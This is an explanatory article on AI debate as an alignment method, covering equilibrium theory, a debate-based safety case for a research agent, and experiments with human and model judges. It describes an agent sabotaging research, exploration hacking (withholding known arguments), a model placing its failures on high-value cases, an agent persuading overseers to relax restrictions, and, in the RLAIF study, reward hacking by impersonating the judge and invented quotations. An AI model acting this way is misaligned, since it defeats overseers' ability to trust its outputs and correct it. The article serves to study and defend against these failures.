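In 2018, Irving and colleagues separated the claim that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium from the claim that some version of gradient descent, such as self-play, can find an approximate equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Training also has to be stable once it reaches an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worried that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against lies, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again.

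How hard this is depends on the type of equilibrium. In prover-estimator debate, the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. Suppose Alice hides her errors in indemnity clauses until Bob learns to doubt her claims about them. She then moves her errors to liability caps. While Bob learns about those, he becomes less suspicious of indemnities, so she moves back. If Bob's training doesn't keep up, the two may keep repeating this cycle.

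Honesty is a dominant strategy in the later protocol of Li and colleagues, so each debater can learn one fixed strategy that remains best whatever its opponent does. They expect this to make training much more stable and tractable in practice, although their results are theoretical.

Dominance doesn't guarantee that training will produce honesty. It means an honest Alice never does worse than a lying one, but both win every time against a Bob who always looks in the wrong place. Alice has a reason to be honest only if Bob plays reasonably well, and even then the difference in reward can be as small as 0.1 percentage points.

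### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. This one is a sketch for the UK AI Security Institute, and much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

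The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and might do one or two weeks of human work in that time. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter.

The developer has to defend four claims:

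1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from rising above ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The procedure M explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a judge at each endpoint. Nobody could run M, but debate is supposed to reach the same result by following a single path through the arguments. The limit on mistakes in equilibrium follows from an oracle theorem and the assumption that M gives true answers.

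Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a developer could make this argument convincingly today. They describe the gaps most clearly when they discuss training. A developer can see when rewards stop improving, but this shows only that the debaters have settled on some strategies. The cause may be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces it. For example, Bob might know an argument that would expose Alice but never use it.

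The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't missing substantial rewards. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably had little left to gain. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model, pick the best, and use the improvement to estimate how much the trained model should have been able to gain by exploring. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust method and expect one to require looking inside the model.

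They prefer this problem to detecting "scheming" because reward is easier to define than a model's intentions. A commenter on the version UK AISI posted online objected that the general problem is hardly any easier. Suppose an AI knows a password that people could check but that random exploration would never find. A complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make the AI reveal it. In the commenter's view, ensuring that an AI reveals everything people can verify is most of the alignment problem. The objection is weaker if the developer needs only the knowledge relevant to one kind of research, but they still have to know when training has extracted enough.

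The case also needs good human input. Since training would use a simulated judge, systematic errors could arise because people are wrong or because the simulation misrepresents them. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in subjects with known answers, and using capability tests to show that the simulator couldn't deceive its developers. They expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. In the comments, Wei Dai worried that debaters could lead judges into unfamiliar situations during training, where a person may give confused answers or need a long time to think.

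### Training during use, and low stakes

A model that seemed honest in training may act differently in deployment, either because the questions are new or because it was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to continue training during deployment. All of the model's answers and actions are debated, and the developer regularly updates it using the same rewards as before deployment.

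This works only if the model can't do much damage before the next update. Let h be the largest loss that a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. (Buhl and colleagues write ρ for h, but ρ already stands for fractional block sensitivity.) With a perfect training objective, online training can keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to

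O(hk√T)

With k = 10 and a constant of 1, the limit for 10,000 decisions is 1,000h, or an average per decision of 10% of the worst possible loss. For a million decisions, the average falls to 1%. But a low average can still include one decision that destroys the company.

The sketch therefore covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm requires many bad actions. The offline datacenter limits what the agent can affect, and the resets make it harder for one session to build on another. Before anyone uses the final paper, a "checker" version of the model debates it n times, and the developers accept the paper only if it passes every time.

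One of the sketch's writers agreed, in reply to a skeptical comment, that the low-stakes claim was its weakest part. The agent might persuade people to relax the restrictions or interfere with its own training in the datacenter. The sketch also defines honesty as giving correct answers, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true arguments to present.

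### A model that chooses when to fail

Even if every claim about training holds, the guarantee is usually for a success rate of 1 − ε. UK AISI warns in its research agenda that this can be misleading, because standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the data, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 contracts and gets 99% of them right. If the ten failures are random, most will probably be on ordinary contracts. But if the model can recognize the ten most valuable contracts and fails on exactly those, the client may lose most of the money at stake, even though the success rate is still 99%.

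The same problem affects the count of bad actions in the safety case. Suppose the research agent takes 1,000 actions per session, has an error rate of 1%, and needs 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more bad actions in one session is about two in ten million. But an agent that takes no bad actions for 99 sessions and 1,000 in the hundredth also has an average error rate of 1%, and its last session has more than enough bad actions to sabotage a paper.

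Buhl and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that every error has the worst possible consequences. Their argument still needs the error rate to stay low within each session, not just on average across sessions. Online training helps if debate detects the first few bad actions and the developer updates the model before the rest. It helps much less if the model chooses errors that debate can't detect, which is the main danger they consider.

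Repeated checking has the same limitation. If each debate misses a flaw 10% of the time and the misses are independent, all five of five debates miss it once in 100,000 times. But if they miss it because of a mistake that the judge always makes, five debates are no better than one.

The guarantee of Li and colleagues is more useful here than one about the average over questions, because under their protocol a lie lowers Alice's expected reward on every individual question. But the guarantee is about incentives, and a trained model may still not have learned the best strategy on rare questions. Suppose each lie loses Alice 1/1,024 of the reward for that question, and she lies on one question in 10,000. Her average reward then falls by about one part in ten million, which is unlikely to be enough for training to correct the lying.

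### Does debate make human judges more accurate?

Experiments can test the assumptions that connect the theorems to real systems, but none of the experiments described here directly tests the asymptotic theorems. The theorems concern exact protocols whose questions can grow without limit. The experiments use short debates, and the judge usually reads the whole exchange instead of ruling on one small step. In 2025, UK AISI still listed testing prover-estimator debate with people or current AI systems as an open problem.

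Studies with human judges test whether people tend to favor the debater who is right. In early results, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but when nothing was hidden, a 2024 study by Kenton and others found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

More recent studies examine judges who start with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

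*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed decisions from 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

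Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among participants who questioned a single AI consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. When small groups read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion among the participants did not raise it further.

This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. If a trained debater won only this often when it was right, the reward would favor being right but would be very noisy.

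The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because Carro and colleagues made the consultant defend the false statement in half of the runs. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol helped human judges more than "open consultancy", where a modern frontier model argues for the answer it prefers. The new experiment doesn't fill that gap. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement about 85% of the time without any debate, so participants would have done much better by copying it. But copying is safe only if participants already have reason to trust the model, and debate is meant for cases where they don't.

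### When a weaker model is the judge

Developers will want to use AI judges because they are cheap and fast. Studies of these judges test whether a weaker model can give a stronger one accurate rewards. The results vary a great deal between models, as these figures from Carro and colleagues show:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
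| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. In separate tests with panels of judges, increasing the panel from three models to seven didn't improve final accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

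Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. Because they have only five pairings, they treat this as a hypothesis. They also note that they are testing only a prerequisite of the safety case.

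Their condition fits the oracle model quite well. The proof applies only if B can find the flaw and the verifier checks the line B points to. But a correct verdict doesn't show that B found the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies measure only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Its collection of expert-checked solutions includes arguments that reach the right verdict, that a program is wrong, but misidentify the error. A study that scores only verdicts would count such an argument as a success, but in doubly-efficient debate B would lose if it pointed to the wrong line.

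### What happens when models train on debate

The most direct evidence about training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the judge that supplies the reward is a model rather than a person. Reward hacking means earning high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors.

The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticized them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

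Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and Alice's peak without Bob.

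The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

This experiment supports the claim that debate training makes the main answer more accurate, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show that both debaters learn to be honest. Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to object almost every time, because only objections earned him votes. Without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. With a weakened judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the stronger judge.

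In the theorems, a false objection loses because the verifier checks the disputed step correctly, but here a debater could persuade the judge to accept one. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. So a debater may be able to identify the right answer without being able to reliably convince the judge of it.

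The researchers matched each version of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob to see whether training had settled. This is more informative than the ordinary win rate, which can stay constant while both debaters change. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This is encouraging evidence of convergence, but it can't rule out exploration hacking, because the comparison includes only strategies the models tried.

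In another test, closer to that problem, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, and training still raised her accuracy to about the same peak as before. They call this test relatively mild. Training can reward the right answers that a model sometimes gives despite being told to fail, but a model that deliberately avoids the right answer may never give one to reward.

It is also unclear how much Bob needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training on 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and visual logic. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting better critiques gave no clear further gain.

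Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The difference may be due to the amount of optimization. Choosing the best of a few dozen solutions gives Alice far less opportunity to find an untrained critic's weaknesses than a long training run does. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic may matter only once Alice has learned to exploit an untrained one.
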